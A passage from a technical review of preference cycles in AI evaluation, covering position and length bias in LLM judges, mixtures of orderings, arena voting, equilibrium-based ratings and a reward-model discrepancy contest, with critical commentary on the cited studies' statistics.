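GPT-3.5-Turbo contradicts itself much more often than GPT-4-Turbo if ties count, but about as often if they do not. It mostly favoured responses because of their position, so averaging its judgments over the two orders left many probabilities near 0.5. Xu and colleagues suggest that other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer responses, then decided which side of 0.5 the average fell on. Such biases produce few cycles because they rank responses consistently. A judge can therefore have a low cycle rate even if its choices depend little on quality.

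Xu and colleagues also measured how inconsistent the judges were. They used the Bradley-Terry formula to predict each probability from the other two in its triple, then calculated how far the prediction was from the judge's actual probability, with 0 meaning perfect agreement. The average was 0.11 to 0.14 for GPT-4-Turbo and about 0.26 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The weaker judge was therefore far less consistent on this measure too, which uses no cut-off for ties.

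### Position bias and the wording of the prompt

To separate position bias from other causes, Xu and colleagues called an instruction consistent if swapping the order of the responses changed none of the three verdicts. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, over 96% of instructions were inconsistent. For GPT-4-Turbo, 217 of the 805 instructions were consistent with the last triple in the table. Only one of its 68 violations occurred on those 217, a rate of 0.5%, compared with 11% on the other instructions.

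Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias contributes to cycles but is not the only cause. One violation in 217 is weak evidence for a second cause. The comparison also does not prove that position bias causes the other 67 violations. Order matters most when two responses are nearly equal, and verdicts on such pairs are also the most likely to form cycles for other reasons.

Averaging a judge's verdicts over both presentation orders reduced GPT-4-Turbo's transitivity violations by 17% to 44% compared with choosing one order at random. It slightly increased GPT-3.5-Turbo's violations because it turned that judge's verdicts into ties.

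Changing the prompt had a less predictable effect. Xu and colleagues tried several prompts on the last triple, including one with a checklist of yes-or-no questions and one that asked the judge to reason step by step before answering:

| Prompt | Instructions consistent under swapping | Violations, with ties | Cycles only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain comparison | 217 | 68 | 23 |
| With a checklist | 227 | 64 | 23 |
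| With step-by-step reasoning | 301 | 153 | 47 |
| With reasoning, and ties allowed as an answer | 210 | 144 | 92 |

Reasoning made the judge less sensitive to order but doubled the number of cycles, which position bias alone would not explain. The checklist made almost no difference. Judges that grade by rubric also produced cycles in the PROSPER training experiments, described in a later section, so explicit criteria do not always prevent cycles.

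### From single instructions to whole systems

Cycles on individual instructions can cancel out when a developer averages over a whole benchmark. Xu and colleagues compared all 190 pairs of 20 systems, with two calls in each order, and found no cycle. When they kept only one randomly chosen call for each comparison, a cycle appeared in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. Over 50 repetitions of the random choice, the average departure from the Bradley-Terry formula was about a third larger than with all four calls.

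The ranking depended on the baseline even without a cycle. Using each system in turn as the baseline produced 20 rankings, and only four systems had the same position in all of them. On average, two rankings agreed on 61% of positions. This figure somewhat overstates the disagreement, because a system that moves up five places also shifts the five it passes down one place each.

Even without a cycle, a ranking can change with the baseline if the win rates violate strong stochastic transitivity, which requires a better system to do at least as well as a worse one against every opponent. Win rates can also depart more mildly from the Bradley-Terry formula. For example, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o tied at 50%, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. Under the formula, GPT-4-Turbo should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%.

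Xu and colleagues recommend a round-robin tournament, in which every system meets every other, followed by a Bradley-Terry fit. They checked the resulting ranking against Chatbot Arena, where people vote on responses. Their measure was Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The last column converts τ into a number of pairs:

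| Method | Kendall's τ | Pairs out of 190 in the opposite order to Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | 0.632 | 35 |
| Round robin | 0.684 | 30 |
| Fixed baseline, corrected for length | 0.821 | 17 |
| Round robin, corrected for length | 0.863 | 13 |

The round robin corrected four or five pairs, while correcting the judge's preference for long responses fixed 17 or 18. Spearman's correlation, which uses positions instead of pairs, shows the same pattern. The round robin raised it from 95.0% to 96.4% with the length correction and from 81.4% to 85.4% without it. On this benchmark, a consistent bias that causes no cycles distorted the ranking more than reliance on a single baseline did.

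Xu and colleagues also propose a tournament in which a new system is compared first with a random opponent and then, one at a time, with whichever remaining opponent is closest to it in estimated strength. A twentieth system needs only five opponents instead of 19, and the final rankings agree with Arena's almost as well as those from the full round robin.

### Measurements from 2026

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, measured cycles in judgments of news summaries. For each of 30 documents, four judges compared eight summaries on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Between 0.8% and 4.1% of triples were cyclic, depending on the judge and criterion, but between 33% and 67% of documents had at least one cycle.

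These ranges differ mostly because eight summaries form 56 triples, and one cyclic triple is enough to count a document. A judge that follows a ranking except for one reversed verdict, on two summaries two places apart, produces exactly one cycle. Llama 3.1 70B produced about 13 cycles on coherence in the whole experiment, spread over ten documents. If each triple independently had a 0.8% chance of being cyclic, about 36% of documents would have a cycle, close to the 33% that Gupta and Kumar found.

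Mistral Small 3.1's cycles, by contrast, were concentrated in certain documents, which a developer could not tell from the average rate alone. Its 4.1% rate on coherence would put a cycle in about 90% of documents if the cycles were spread evenly, but only half had one. On the worst document, 17 of the 56 triples were cyclic, which is no better than the average of 14 expected from coin flips.

Cycle rates were higher for longer responses. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) had three judges compare long answers to open-ended questions. Each judge made each comparison three times, and the majority verdict counted. The cycle rate was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Random guessing may produce a cycle more than 25% of the time here, because they set aside some triples as untestable, for instance when one answer won both of the first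 two comparisons. If they excluded every triple whose first two verdicts already ruled out a cycle, guessing would produce a cycle in half of those left.

The same three judges each agreed with human preferences between 68% and 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash contradicted itself three times as often as GPT-4o but was only about one percentage point less accurate.

*Can LLMs Rank?* tested three small models on decisions about who should get help first, using records of homeless households and emergency patients. In each of four datasets, the models compared every pair among 30 people and 40% of the pairs among several hundred. Llama 3 8B was the most consistent by the Kendall-Smith coefficient on all four datasets. Qwen 2.5 7B was the least consistent on three, but its rankings changed least between runs on all four. A developer's choice between these two models could therefore depend on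 which kind of consistency they checked.

The study also reports that the share of cyclic triples stayed constant as the number of people grew. The expected share would stay constant for any judge, because the smaller groups were random samples from the larger ones, and a random triple from a random sample is a random triple from the whole set. The result therefore doesn't support the study's inference that the models' errors do not follow a Bradley-Terry model with equally spaced strengths, which predicts a sharp fall.

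### Cycles as noise

One explanation is that a judge has a single underlying ranking but sometimes gives verdicts that depart from it. Cycles should then be most common among items of similar quality, as Xu and colleagues found. They should also become rarer as the developer averages more verdicts, which is consistent with the absence of cycles among whole systems.

If cycles are errors, a natural remedy is to reverse the fewest verdicts needed to remove them, much like Kemeny's rule in the earlier section on ranking methods. Gupta and Kumar tested this on the coherence verdicts, comparing the repaired rankings of the eight summarisation systems with human rankings. With Llama 3.1 70B, Kendall's τ rose from 0.57 for a plain ranking by win rate to 0.64. With GPT-4o mini it fell from 0.71 to 0.64, and with the other two judges it did not change. Eight systems form 28 pairs, so each of these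 changes is equivalent to one pair switching order. Repair left Mistral Small's ranking almost unrelated to the human one, at 0.07, so making a poor judge's verdicts consistent does not necessarily improve its ranking.

Another remedy is to give inconsistent judges less influence. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, combined eight small judges this way. Their method, BT-σ, extends the Bradley-Terry model by giving each judge k a number σₖ and setting the probability that the judge prefers X to Y to

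1 / (1 + e^(−(s(X) − s(Y)) / σₖ)),

where s(X) and s(Y) are strengths shared by all the judges. A large σₖ brings the judge's probabilities closer to 50% and reduces its influence on the ranking. The method estimates the strengths and the judges' numbers together, without human labels.

The estimated weight 1/σₖ correlated more strongly with how free each judge's comparisons were of cycles (0.90 on news summaries and 0.93 on dialogue responses) than with the judge's agreement with human rankings (0.72 and 0.67). Weighting the judges raised the combined ranking's correlation with human rankings from 0.494 to 0.505 on summaries and from 0.585 to 0.599 on dialogue. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the method will keep a bias that most judges share and apply consistently.

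The study reports an average cycle rate of 0.44 for judgments of how engaging dialogue responses are, but this figure needs caution. With six responses per dialogue, at most 8 of the 20 triples can be cyclic, so an ordinary cycle rate cannot exceed 0.40. The figure may come from probabilities recorded before the researchers averaged the two orders in which each pair was shown. If a judge favours whichever response comes first, X can then beat Y in one order and lose to it in the other, which can push the count above the usual limit.

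Developers can also try to prevent cycles by removing non-transitive preferences from a judge's training data, as the ELSPR method does. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), who cite ELSPR in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, object that such work treats intransitivity only as a fault to correct, when it may reveal something about the model.

### Cycles as a mixture of orderings

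Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model holds several orderings, each consistent by itself, and answers according to one or another. Its pooled answers can then form a cycle for the same reason that the votes of Ann, Ben and Cleo did. The different orderings may come from training text written by millions of people with incompatible values.

Seven open-weight models compared items within four sets of 50: jokes, moral dilemmas, US cities to rank by population, and isotopes to rank by half-life. The dilemmas came from the Moral Machine experiment, in which a car must hit one of two people. Each model compared every pair many times, with four wordings of the prompt and the two items in both orders. None of the items were responses to a user's prompt, so the results are only indirect evidence about how models judge responses.

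Their test for a single noisy ordering has four steps:

1. Give each item a Borda score, its average win rate against all the others.
2. Find the curve that best predicts win rates from differences in Borda scores, requiring only that a larger difference never lowers the predicted win rate.
3. Simulate 1,000 sets of results from that curve.
4. Measure how far the real and simulated results fall short of strong stochastic transitivity, and compare them.

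The real violations were larger than the simulated ones in nearly all cases. This also held when the researchers analysed each wording and order separately, so pooling different prompts does not explain it. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

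A model can fail this test and still have a single ordering, because the test assumes that the same curve applies to every pair, and some pairs may be harder to compare than others. Suppose a model prefers A to B and B to C 90% of the time, but A to C only 60% of the time because those two are hard to compare. These rates violate strong stochastic transitivity, even though all three preferences fit the order A, B, C.

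Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five orderings. For each answer, the fitted model picks an ordering at random according to its weight, then chooses between the items by a coin flip or by that ordering's Bradley-Terry strengths. They summarised the weights as an effective number of orderings, which is 1 when one ordering has all the weight and 2 when two share it equally. On the moral dilemmas, this number ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, and was 2.6 for human answers.

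To check whether the extra orderings were merely fitting noise, the researchers predicted the results of pairs they had left out of the fit. The mixture usually predicted these at least as well as a single ordering did. The largest gains were on moral dilemmas and half-lives, with little or no gain on jokes and city populations. Accurate predictions on left-out pairs are better evidence than a close fit, but the study did not compare the mixture with a model in which a judge weighs several qualities at once. Such a model can also produce cycles.

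The mixture explanation does not easily account for Gemma 4 31B's inconsistency. The fit found a single ordering on three of the four tasks, yet the model failed the test for a single noisy ordering on all four. Either the fit missed some of the model's orderings, or something other than a mixture causes at least part of the inconsistency.

A mixture of orderings can reflect conflicting factual mistakes rather than different values. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third in population in two of its orderings and 41st in the one with the most weight, although Denver is 19th. Among triples that included Denver, 13.8% violated strong stochastic transitivity, compared with 5.7% overall. A developer would want to correct these mistakes.

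On the moral dilemmas, the different human orderings may be worth keeping. The most common, with 59% of the weight, protected children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, protected doctors, executives and people who obeyed the crossing signal. Gemma 4 31B's single ordering resembled the first, with a correlation of 0.68. As a judge, Gemma would be more consistent than the population but would leave out the minority's view. A method that rewards consistency, such as BT-σ, could give Gemma more influence.

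### Observations that would tell the explanations apart

The most direct test is to repeat the same three comparisons many times, in both orders, until the win rates are precise. If the judge has one ordering and the same amount of noise on every item, any cycle will eventually disappear, because the better item in each pair wins more than half the time. If the cycle remains, the size of the win rates limits what could have caused it:

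| Source of the verdicts | Highest possible value of the lowest win rate in a three-way cycle |
|---|---|
| One ordering, with equal noise on every item | No cycle |
| One scale of quality, with noise that differs between items | 61.8% |
| A mixture of orderings | 66.7% |
| Standards that change with the pair being compared | 100% |

The second limit is the theorem by Savage mentioned earlier, which assumes that the noise on each item is independent. The third is that the three win rates in a cycle can add up to at most 200%, however many orderings a judge mixes, because any one ordering agrees with at most two of the three results. If a judge picked X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X 90% of the time each, the rates would add up to 270%, which no mixture could produce. The judge would have to apply different standards to different pairs, for instance judging accuracy in one comparison and tone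 in another.

The published cycle rates cannot settle the question because they show how often cycles occurred, but not how large the win rates in them were. Xu and colleagues made only four calls per pair, and Gupta and Kumar made three. Chawla and colleagues collected more answers per pair, so their data would suit this test better.

Another test is to ask for all three comparisons in one conversation. If a judge picks one ordering per conversation and keeps to it, cycles should appear only when separate conversations are pooled, whereas a standard that changes with the pair should also produce cycles within a conversation. This evidence would be weaker, since a model may repeat its earlier reasoning for consistency. Chawla and colleagues suggest looking for the orderings in a model's written reasoning or internal activations, which would show whether they exist outside the statistical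 fit.

How a developer should handle a cycle depends on its cause. If the cause is noise, more samples help. If the cause is a mixture of orderings, more samples only measure the cycle more precisely, and the developer has to decide which orderings should count. If the judge's standard changes with the pair, the developer can avoid cycles by having the judge grade each response separately on fixed criteria.

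## Cycles and game-theoretic ratings in comparisons of AI systems

A judge's comparisons may be inconsistent on single prompts but still rank whole systems consistently once a developer pools them. Researchers have applied the ranking and equilibrium methods described earlier to several real populations, mostly game-playing programs and language models. The results suggest how many cycles remain after pooling, and under what conditions.

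### Programs that play games

The clearest cycles among AI systems come from games. For example, Balduzzi and colleagues found a cycle among three Go programs. They found a different problem in an Atari benchmark, which included too many games that suited programs. Lanctot and colleagues also cite evidence of intransitivity in records of human chess.

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) found in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that cycles are most common at intermediate skill, just as a spinning top is widest in the middle. Beginners lose to nearly everyone, and near-perfect players leave opponents little to exploit. Players between these extremes have many styles, each strong against some opponents and weak against others. If reward models followed this pattern, cycles would be rarer among excellent candidates than among mediocre ones. But skill here means closeness to perfect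 play, so the best candidates in a particular pool could still be at the intermediate level where cycles are common.

### Tasks as voters

Lanctot and colleagues' Voting-as-Evaluation framework treats each task as a voter that ranks the agents by their scores on it, then combines the rankings with a voting rule. Scores on different tasks don't need a common scale, and an evaluator can give a task more weight by counting its vote several times. When agents play against each other, each game is a vote.

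One test ranked eight reinforcement-learning agents by their results on 54 Atari games. No two games produced the same ranking, but an agent called Rainbow beat each of the others on a majority of games. All nine voting rules in the test ranked Rainbow first, as did Elo. Nash averaging put all its weight on four of the 54 games and gave a four-way tie that included Rainbow. When a human and a randomly playing agent were added, three of the four games that received weight changed, and the human replaced one of the tied agents. The voting rules still ranked the original eight in almost the same order.

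The results were similar on AgentBench, which tests 25 language models on eight tasks such as using a database or shopping online. GPT-4 came first on seven tasks and beat every other model overall. But Nash averaging put 86% of its weight on web shopping, the only task GPT-4 did not win, and ranked GPT-4 level with GPT-3.5. In a smaller test with seven prompts for summarising text, one prompt beat all the others by majority vote, but Nash averaging ranked it last.

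The advantage over Elo is harder to establish. Elo also put GPT-4 first on AgentBench, but it rated ChatGLM2 above Claude Instant, even though Claude Instant beat ChatGLM2 on more tasks than it lost. Whether this ranking is a mistake depends on whether head-to-head results or total wins matter more. The Diplomacy experiment described earlier is stronger evidence because it tested predictions of new games. Copeland predicted them better than Elo did, but Borda did not.

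Some of these populations had no overall winner. Lanctot and colleagues compared 150 agents on 46 tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world. No agent beat all the others when each had one attempt at a task, but the same agent did so with two, three, five and eight attempts. In another test, the researchers treated groups of metrics from HELM, a large set of language-model benchmarks, as voters comparing 37 models. With equal votes, text-davinci-002 beat or tied with every other model. When they counted toxicity five times, and bias and fairness three times each, every model lost to some other, so the new weights created a cycle of defeats.

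The iterative version of maximal lotteries sorts models into levels, and Lanctot and colleagues interpret a level with several members as a sign of a cycle. But a level with exactly two members, such as ChatGLM2 and text-bison on AgentBench, is a tie, because if either model beat the other, it would get all the weight.

### Votes in chatbot arenas

The most direct test for cycles in people's votes uses an early release of Chatbot Arena data, with 33,000 conversations and 20 models. Lanctot and colleagues found three models that formed a cycle:

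| Winner | Loser | Lead in votes |
|---|---|---|
| RWKV-4-Raven-14B | ChatGLM-6B | 20 |
| ChatGLM-6B | GPT4All-13B-snoozy | 2 |
| GPT4All-13B-snoozy | RWKV-4-Raven-14B | 2 |

The maximal lottery for this group gives GPT4All 83% of the weight and each of the others 8%, because GPT4All's weight is proportional to the 20-vote margin between the other two.

All three models were in the lower half of the ranking. The published margins and Copeland counts together determine the result of every pair, so all the cycles can be counted. Only four of the 1,140 groups of three models are cyclic, whereas coin flips would produce about 285. There is no cycle among the top 11 models. All four cycles depend on ChatGLM's two-vote lead over GPT4All. If one person had voted for GPT4All instead of ChatGLM, those two would have tied and the data would contain no three-way cycle.

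Khalaf and colleagues used a larger, later set of votes, cast from April to July 2025 on LMArena, as Chatbot Arena was then called. They kept the four most common languages and the 23 models that had been compared often enough, which left 37,109 votes. The maximal lottery for the pooled votes put all its weight on one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. No other model beat it, so it could not belong to a cycle, and choosing the model that users liked best did not require resolving one. The lottery does not show whether there were cycles among the other 22 models.

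### Repeated prompts

A pooled result depends on which prompts users happen to send. In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) simulated how this affects developers who pursue high ratings. They described each model by its ability at several skills and each prompt by the skills it tests. At every step they added a new model designed to get the highest rating. With Elo, successive models improved mainly at the skill that was already most common among the prompts. Adding prompts chosen because they distinguished between the models made this worse. With equilibrium ratings, the models improved at different skills in turn.

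The equilibrium ratings come from a three-player game. One player picks a prompt, and the other two, the king and the rebel, each pick a language model. A judge compares the two responses. The king's payoff ranges from −1 for a clear loss to +1 for a clear win, and the rebel receives the opposite. If both pick the same model, the rebel receives −1, to discourage copying. As in the game behind deviation ratings, the prompt player's payoff is the size of the difference between the responses, and a model's rating is the king's deviation gain from always choosing it.

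Such a game can have many equilibria, so the method needs a rule for selecting one. A natural rule is to start from the most even distribution over each player's options and move gradually towards an equilibrium, but copies of an option distort that starting point. With nine copies of one prompt and one of another, an even distribution gives the first prompt 90% of the weight. Liu and colleagues therefore use a measure of evenness that counts identical options as one, which gives each prompt 50%.

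They tested the method on 17 language models and 500 difficult prompts, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. Without extra prompts, the equilibrium ranking was close to Elo's, with a few models moving one or two places. The researchers then added copies of prompts on which the top-ranked model did badly. By 250 copies, that model had dropped well down the Elo ranking, but it stayed first under the equilibrium ratings even with 500. When they used the ordinary measure of evenness, the equilibrium rankings changed too.

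The method is designed so that exact copies cannot affect its ranking, so the more informative result of the test is how far Elo moved. Liu and colleagues also tried near-copies, for which stability is not guaranteed, and report that the rankings deteriorated gradually. They warn against reading the results as an objective ranking, because the top-ranked model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, was also the judge, and a judge may favour its own responses. Like other clone-invariant methods, this one has the drawback of ignoring repetition even when it is meaningful. If 250 real users have the same problem, a model that handles it badly probably should fall in the ranking.

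### Users who speak different languages

Pooling also combines users who may want different things. Khalaf and colleagues looked for pairs of models on which language groups disagreed. They calculated how often two groups, drawn at random in proportion to their votes, would prefer opposite models. For the five most disputed pairs, the figure was between 42% and 47%. The number of comparisons in each language is in brackets:

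| Languages preferring the first model | Languages preferring the second model | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Chinese (5), Polish (17), Russian (10) | Opus 4: English (54) | 46.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick: Chinese (8), Polish (13), Russian (13) | Gemma 3: English (64) | 45.3% |
| Mistral Medium: English (127) | Llama 4 Maverick: Chinese (19), Polish (30), Russian (14) | 44.3% |
| o4 Mini: English (115) | Gemini 2.5 Pro: Chinese (10), Polish (28), Russian (11) | 41.9% |
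| Qwen3 30B: Chinese (10), Polish (20) | Sonnet 3.7: English (64), Russian (8) | 41.5% |

These percentages measure how a pair's votes are divided between the languages that prefer each model, not how strongly those languages disagree. If languages with a share s of the votes prefer one model and the rest prefer the other, the published rate equals 2s(1 − s), which cannot exceed 50%. For the first pair, English has 54 of the 86 votes, or 63%, so the rate is 2 × 0.63 × 0.37 = 0.47. It would be the same whether English speakers preferred Opus 4 narrowly or overwhelmingly.

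The samples are also small. If two models were equally good in every language, chance would rank them one way in English and the opposite way in all three other languages about one time in eight. The 23 models form 253 pairs, so chance alone should produce a few such splits among closely matched models. The table is therefore weak evidence that any particular pair divides speakers of different languages, but it does show that the pooled ranking gives little assurance about the preferences of Chinese speakers, who cast only 7% of the votes.

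Robust lotteries are meant to protect such groups. The method starts with a separate margin matrix for each group. The developer chooses a number ρ between 0 and 1, the largest share of the total weight that can be moved from some groups to others. The robust lottery has the best worst-case margin over all opponents and all populations that such moves can produce. It is the ordinary maximal lottery for the pooled votes when ρ is 0, and it protects each group as if that group were the whole population when ρ is 1. A linear program finds it in either case.

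In the earlier example with English and Spanish speakers, the ordinary lottery always chooses model 1 when English speakers are a small majority, but model 1 wins only 20% of the time against model 3 among Spanish speakers. With ρ = 1, the robust lottery chooses model 1 with probability 2/3 and model 2 with probability 1/3, and it wins at least 40% of the time against every model in both groups. No lottery can guarantee both groups more than 40% in this example, whereas a maximal lottery guarantees 50% to a single population.

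On the LMArena votes, the robust lottery spread its weight over four models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. Khalaf and colleagues computed lotteries from 80% of the votes and tested them on the rest. As ρ rose, the win rate of the worst-off group improved, while the win rates of the best-off groups fell modestly. They plot these changes without stating their size. They found the same pattern on HUMAINE, a set of votes that records voters' demographic background, when they grouped voters by ethnicity.

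Robust lotteries also fitted new data better. The ordinary lottery's win rate was about six percentage points lower on the held-out votes than on the votes used to compute the lottery, compared with a gap of about two points for the robust lottery with ρ = 1. The held-out fifth of the votes contains only about 30 per pair, so sampling error probably explains much of the six-point gap.

### A separate equilibrium for each prompt

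A developer who can send each prompt to a different model can use different lotteries for different prompts. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* introduced NashEval in September 2026, a method that learns an equilibrium for each context, such as a prompt or a group of users. People compare only a few models on any one prompt, so NashEval first predicts the missing margins from the prompt. It then corrects the predictions with the recorded votes, giving more weight to votes on models that people rarely compare in that context. Finally, it trains a network to turn a context directly into a lottery, which avoids solving a new game for every prompt.

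The main measure of success is exploitability, the average margin by which an opponent who knows the true preferences for each context can beat the lottery. It is zero for a perfect equilibrium. One test used ten language models and 8,742 prompts from RouterBench, and another used five driving agents in 256 simulated settings. Three judges, each consistent on its own, supplied the preferences in both tests.

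| Method | Language models | Driving agents |
|---|---|---|
| NashEval | 0.380 | 0.066 |
| NashEval without the correction | 0.398 | 0.068 |
| Bradley-Terry for each context, with correction | 0.395 | 0.099 |
| Bradley-Terry for each context, without correction | 0.401 | 0.232 |
| One maximal lottery for all contexts | 0.423 | 0.105 |

NashEval did best in both tests, but allowing for cycles was the main reason only for the driving agents. For language models, replacing the single lottery with a corrected Bradley-Terry model for each prompt lowered exploitability by 0.028. Moving from that model to NashEval, which can represent cycles, lowered it by a further 0.015. Without the correction, allowing for cycles lowered it by only 0.003. For the driving agents, using the context lowered exploitability by 0.006, and allowing for cycles lowered it by 0.033.

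Even the lowest exploitability for language models, 0.380, is far from equilibrium, since a well-informed opponent would win 69% of the time. In direct comparisons, the uncorrected Bradley-Terry model also beat NashEval by a margin of 0.014, although NashEval is described in the paper's text as ahead of every competitor. Predicting which models people will prefer on a single prompt remains difficult, and errors in those predictions may matter more than the choice between a score and a lottery.

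### Accuracy and efficiency as voters

Cycles are much easier to find when the voters are measures of different qualities. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, studied HELM's results for MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects. For each subject, every metric ranks the models, and one model beats another if more metrics prefer it. On formal logic, three models had these results:

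| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length of output (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length. Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. The rankings on the three metrics follow the same pattern as the votes of Ann, Ben and Cleo.

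Gordienko and colleagues found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. They had many chances to find one in each subject, because they searched every choice of three metrics from six and every group of three from as many as 23 models, or up to 35,420 combinations. When they instead tested 83 fixed sets of three to nine models with many combinations of metrics, the majority results were transitive in 93.7% of 198,702 cases, compared with 66.6% expected for random rankings.

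The second figure makes cycles look rarer than they would be in many practical choices, because four of the six metrics in this test were slightly different ways of scoring the same answers. The results with three metrics separate the cases:

| Metrics that vote | Transitive results |
|---|---|
| Three measures of accuracy | 100% |
| Two measures of accuracy, one of efficiency | 99.94% |
| One measure of accuracy, two of efficiency | 80.84% |

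When two of the three metrics nearly agree, together they decide almost every comparison, so the results nearly follow a single ranking, which cannot contain a cycle. Cycles become common only when no pair of metrics decides most comparisons.

Metrics can conflict without producing a cycle. Suppose the models can be arranged in a line so that each metric's ranking falls steadily on either side of its top model. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority votes are transitive when an odd number of voters, here the metrics, have single-peaked preferences. With three models, the one in the middle of the line is never ranked last. In the formal logic example, each model comes last on one metric, so no such line exists. In human aging, two versions of GPT-4 and one of GPT-3.5 each came first on a different metric, but the older GPT-4 came last on none.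 It therefore fits in the middle of the line, and it beat both of the others.

A developer who needs only a winner faces fewer problems than one who needs a complete ranking. When accuracy, time and length each counted as a vote, one model beat all the others in 3,965 of 4,731 cases, or 84%. The share was 95% for a set of classifiers judged on accuracy and two kinds of robustness, and 76% for another set judged on accuracy, training time and prediction time. The winners on MMLU were fairly stable. Gordienko and colleagues redrew the test questions at random and recalculated all three metrics. In cases where the full ranking had been transitive, the original winner still beat every other model 87% of the time, on average.

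### The level at which cycles appear

Cycles among language models are common between competing metrics but rare in pooled votes. Xu and colleagues found a similar contrast between single instructions and whole systems.

Some arithmetic shows why pooling has this effect. Suppose that X always beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X on 3% of prompts, and that all three results are reversed on another 3%. These prompts cancel out, and the remaining 94% decide the ranking. Now suppose that all 6% follow the first pattern, adding 0.06 to the margins of X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. If X is the best of the three on the other prompts and Z the worst, the pooled results form a cycle only if X wins less than about 53.2% of its comparisons with Z on those prompts. Pooled cycles should therefore occur mainly among systems of nearly equal quality, where sampling error can also produce them.

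Much less cancels out with three metrics, because each has a third of the votes. The Go programs show that a cycle can also survive averaging over many games, when one program's style reliably defeats another's. For reward models, a cycle among clearly unequal candidates would be surprising if an oracle compares them on one large, shared set of prompts and the developer pools the verdicts. A cycle is far more likely if the developer counts wins by domain or by quality, as in the invented example of coding, medicine and poetry.

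## Contests between reward models and between judges

Reward models and judges can also be contestants. In January 2026, Luo and colleagues published a contest that paired every reward model with every other. Each pair had its own test items, so cycles were possible even though one oracle judged every pair. Other studies give all contestants the same items, so a cycle can appear only if someone counts results by domain.

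### How the maximum-discrepancy contest works

Reward models agree on most easy comparisons, so labelling random items reveals little about which model is better. The Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competition looks for disagreements first and labels only those. It has five steps:

1. The researchers drew 1,000 prompts from six public benchmarks, rewritten to be harder and more varied. Five language models, chosen at random from 20, answered each prompt. This gave ten pairs of responses per prompt, or 10,000 in all.
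2. Each reward model scored every response. The researchers subtracted the model's lowest score and divided by its range, so that every model's scores ran from 0 to 1.
3. For each pair of reward models, they compared how strongly the two preferred one response to the other, and kept the ten response pairs with the largest gaps.
4. An oracle, Claude Sonnet 4, picked the better response in each of these pairs. A reward model won the item if it agreed with the oracle and its opponent did not.
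5. The researchers entered the wins in a matrix, converted them to win rates and fitted Bradley-Terry strengths.

Suppose reward model A scores responses X and Y at 0.9 and 0.3, while B scores them at 0.2 and 0.7. A scores X higher by 0.6 and B scores Y higher by 0.5, so the gap between their margins is 1.1. If the oracle picks X, A wins. A large gap does not guarantee a winner, however. If A scores X higher by 0.95 and B by 0.05, the gap is 0.9, but neither can win the item because both score X higher.

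Ten reward models form 45 pairs, so the oracle had to label only 450 items instead of 10,000. The rescaling in the second step affects which items the oracle labels. If a model's scores usually lie between 0 and 10 but it once gives −90, that one score shrinks a rescaled 5-point difference from 0.5 to 0.05. The largest gaps in that model's contests then come mostly from its opponents' strongest preferences. This helps an opponent that is usually right when most confident and hurts one that is not.

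### The results and the room they leave for cycles

The last column of this table gives the average scores that Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, reported for seven of the ten models:

| Reward model | Bradley-Terry strength | Agreement with oracle | RewardBench 2 average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 2.488 | 91.6% | 75.8 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 1.271 | 74.8% | 76.7 |
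| Reward-Model-Mistral-7B | 0.753 | 65.3% | – |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 0.065 | 49.9% | 73.9 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 0.000 | 48.3% | – |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | −0.185 | 44.1% | 73.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | −0.455 | 37.6% | 78.4 |
| Reward-Model-Deberta-v3-large | −0.507 | 36.7% | – |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | −1.007 | 26.0% | 74.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | −1.059 | 24.9% | 84.1 |

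The agreement figures cover only comparisons on which two models disagree, so they do not measure ordinary accuracy. Exactly one of the two models matches the oracle each time, so the average over all models should be close to 50%, and here it is 49.9%. The last model was wrong in three quarters of its disagreements, but it may still be right about most ordinary comparisons.

Luo and colleagues say that the match between strengths and agreement rates confirms that the strengths are reliable. But the two measures would rank the models in the same order even if the results contained many cycles, because Bradley-Terry strengths rank models by total wins when all pairs meet equally often. The fitted strengths imply that the top model wins 91.6% of its contests on average, which is exactly its agreement rate.

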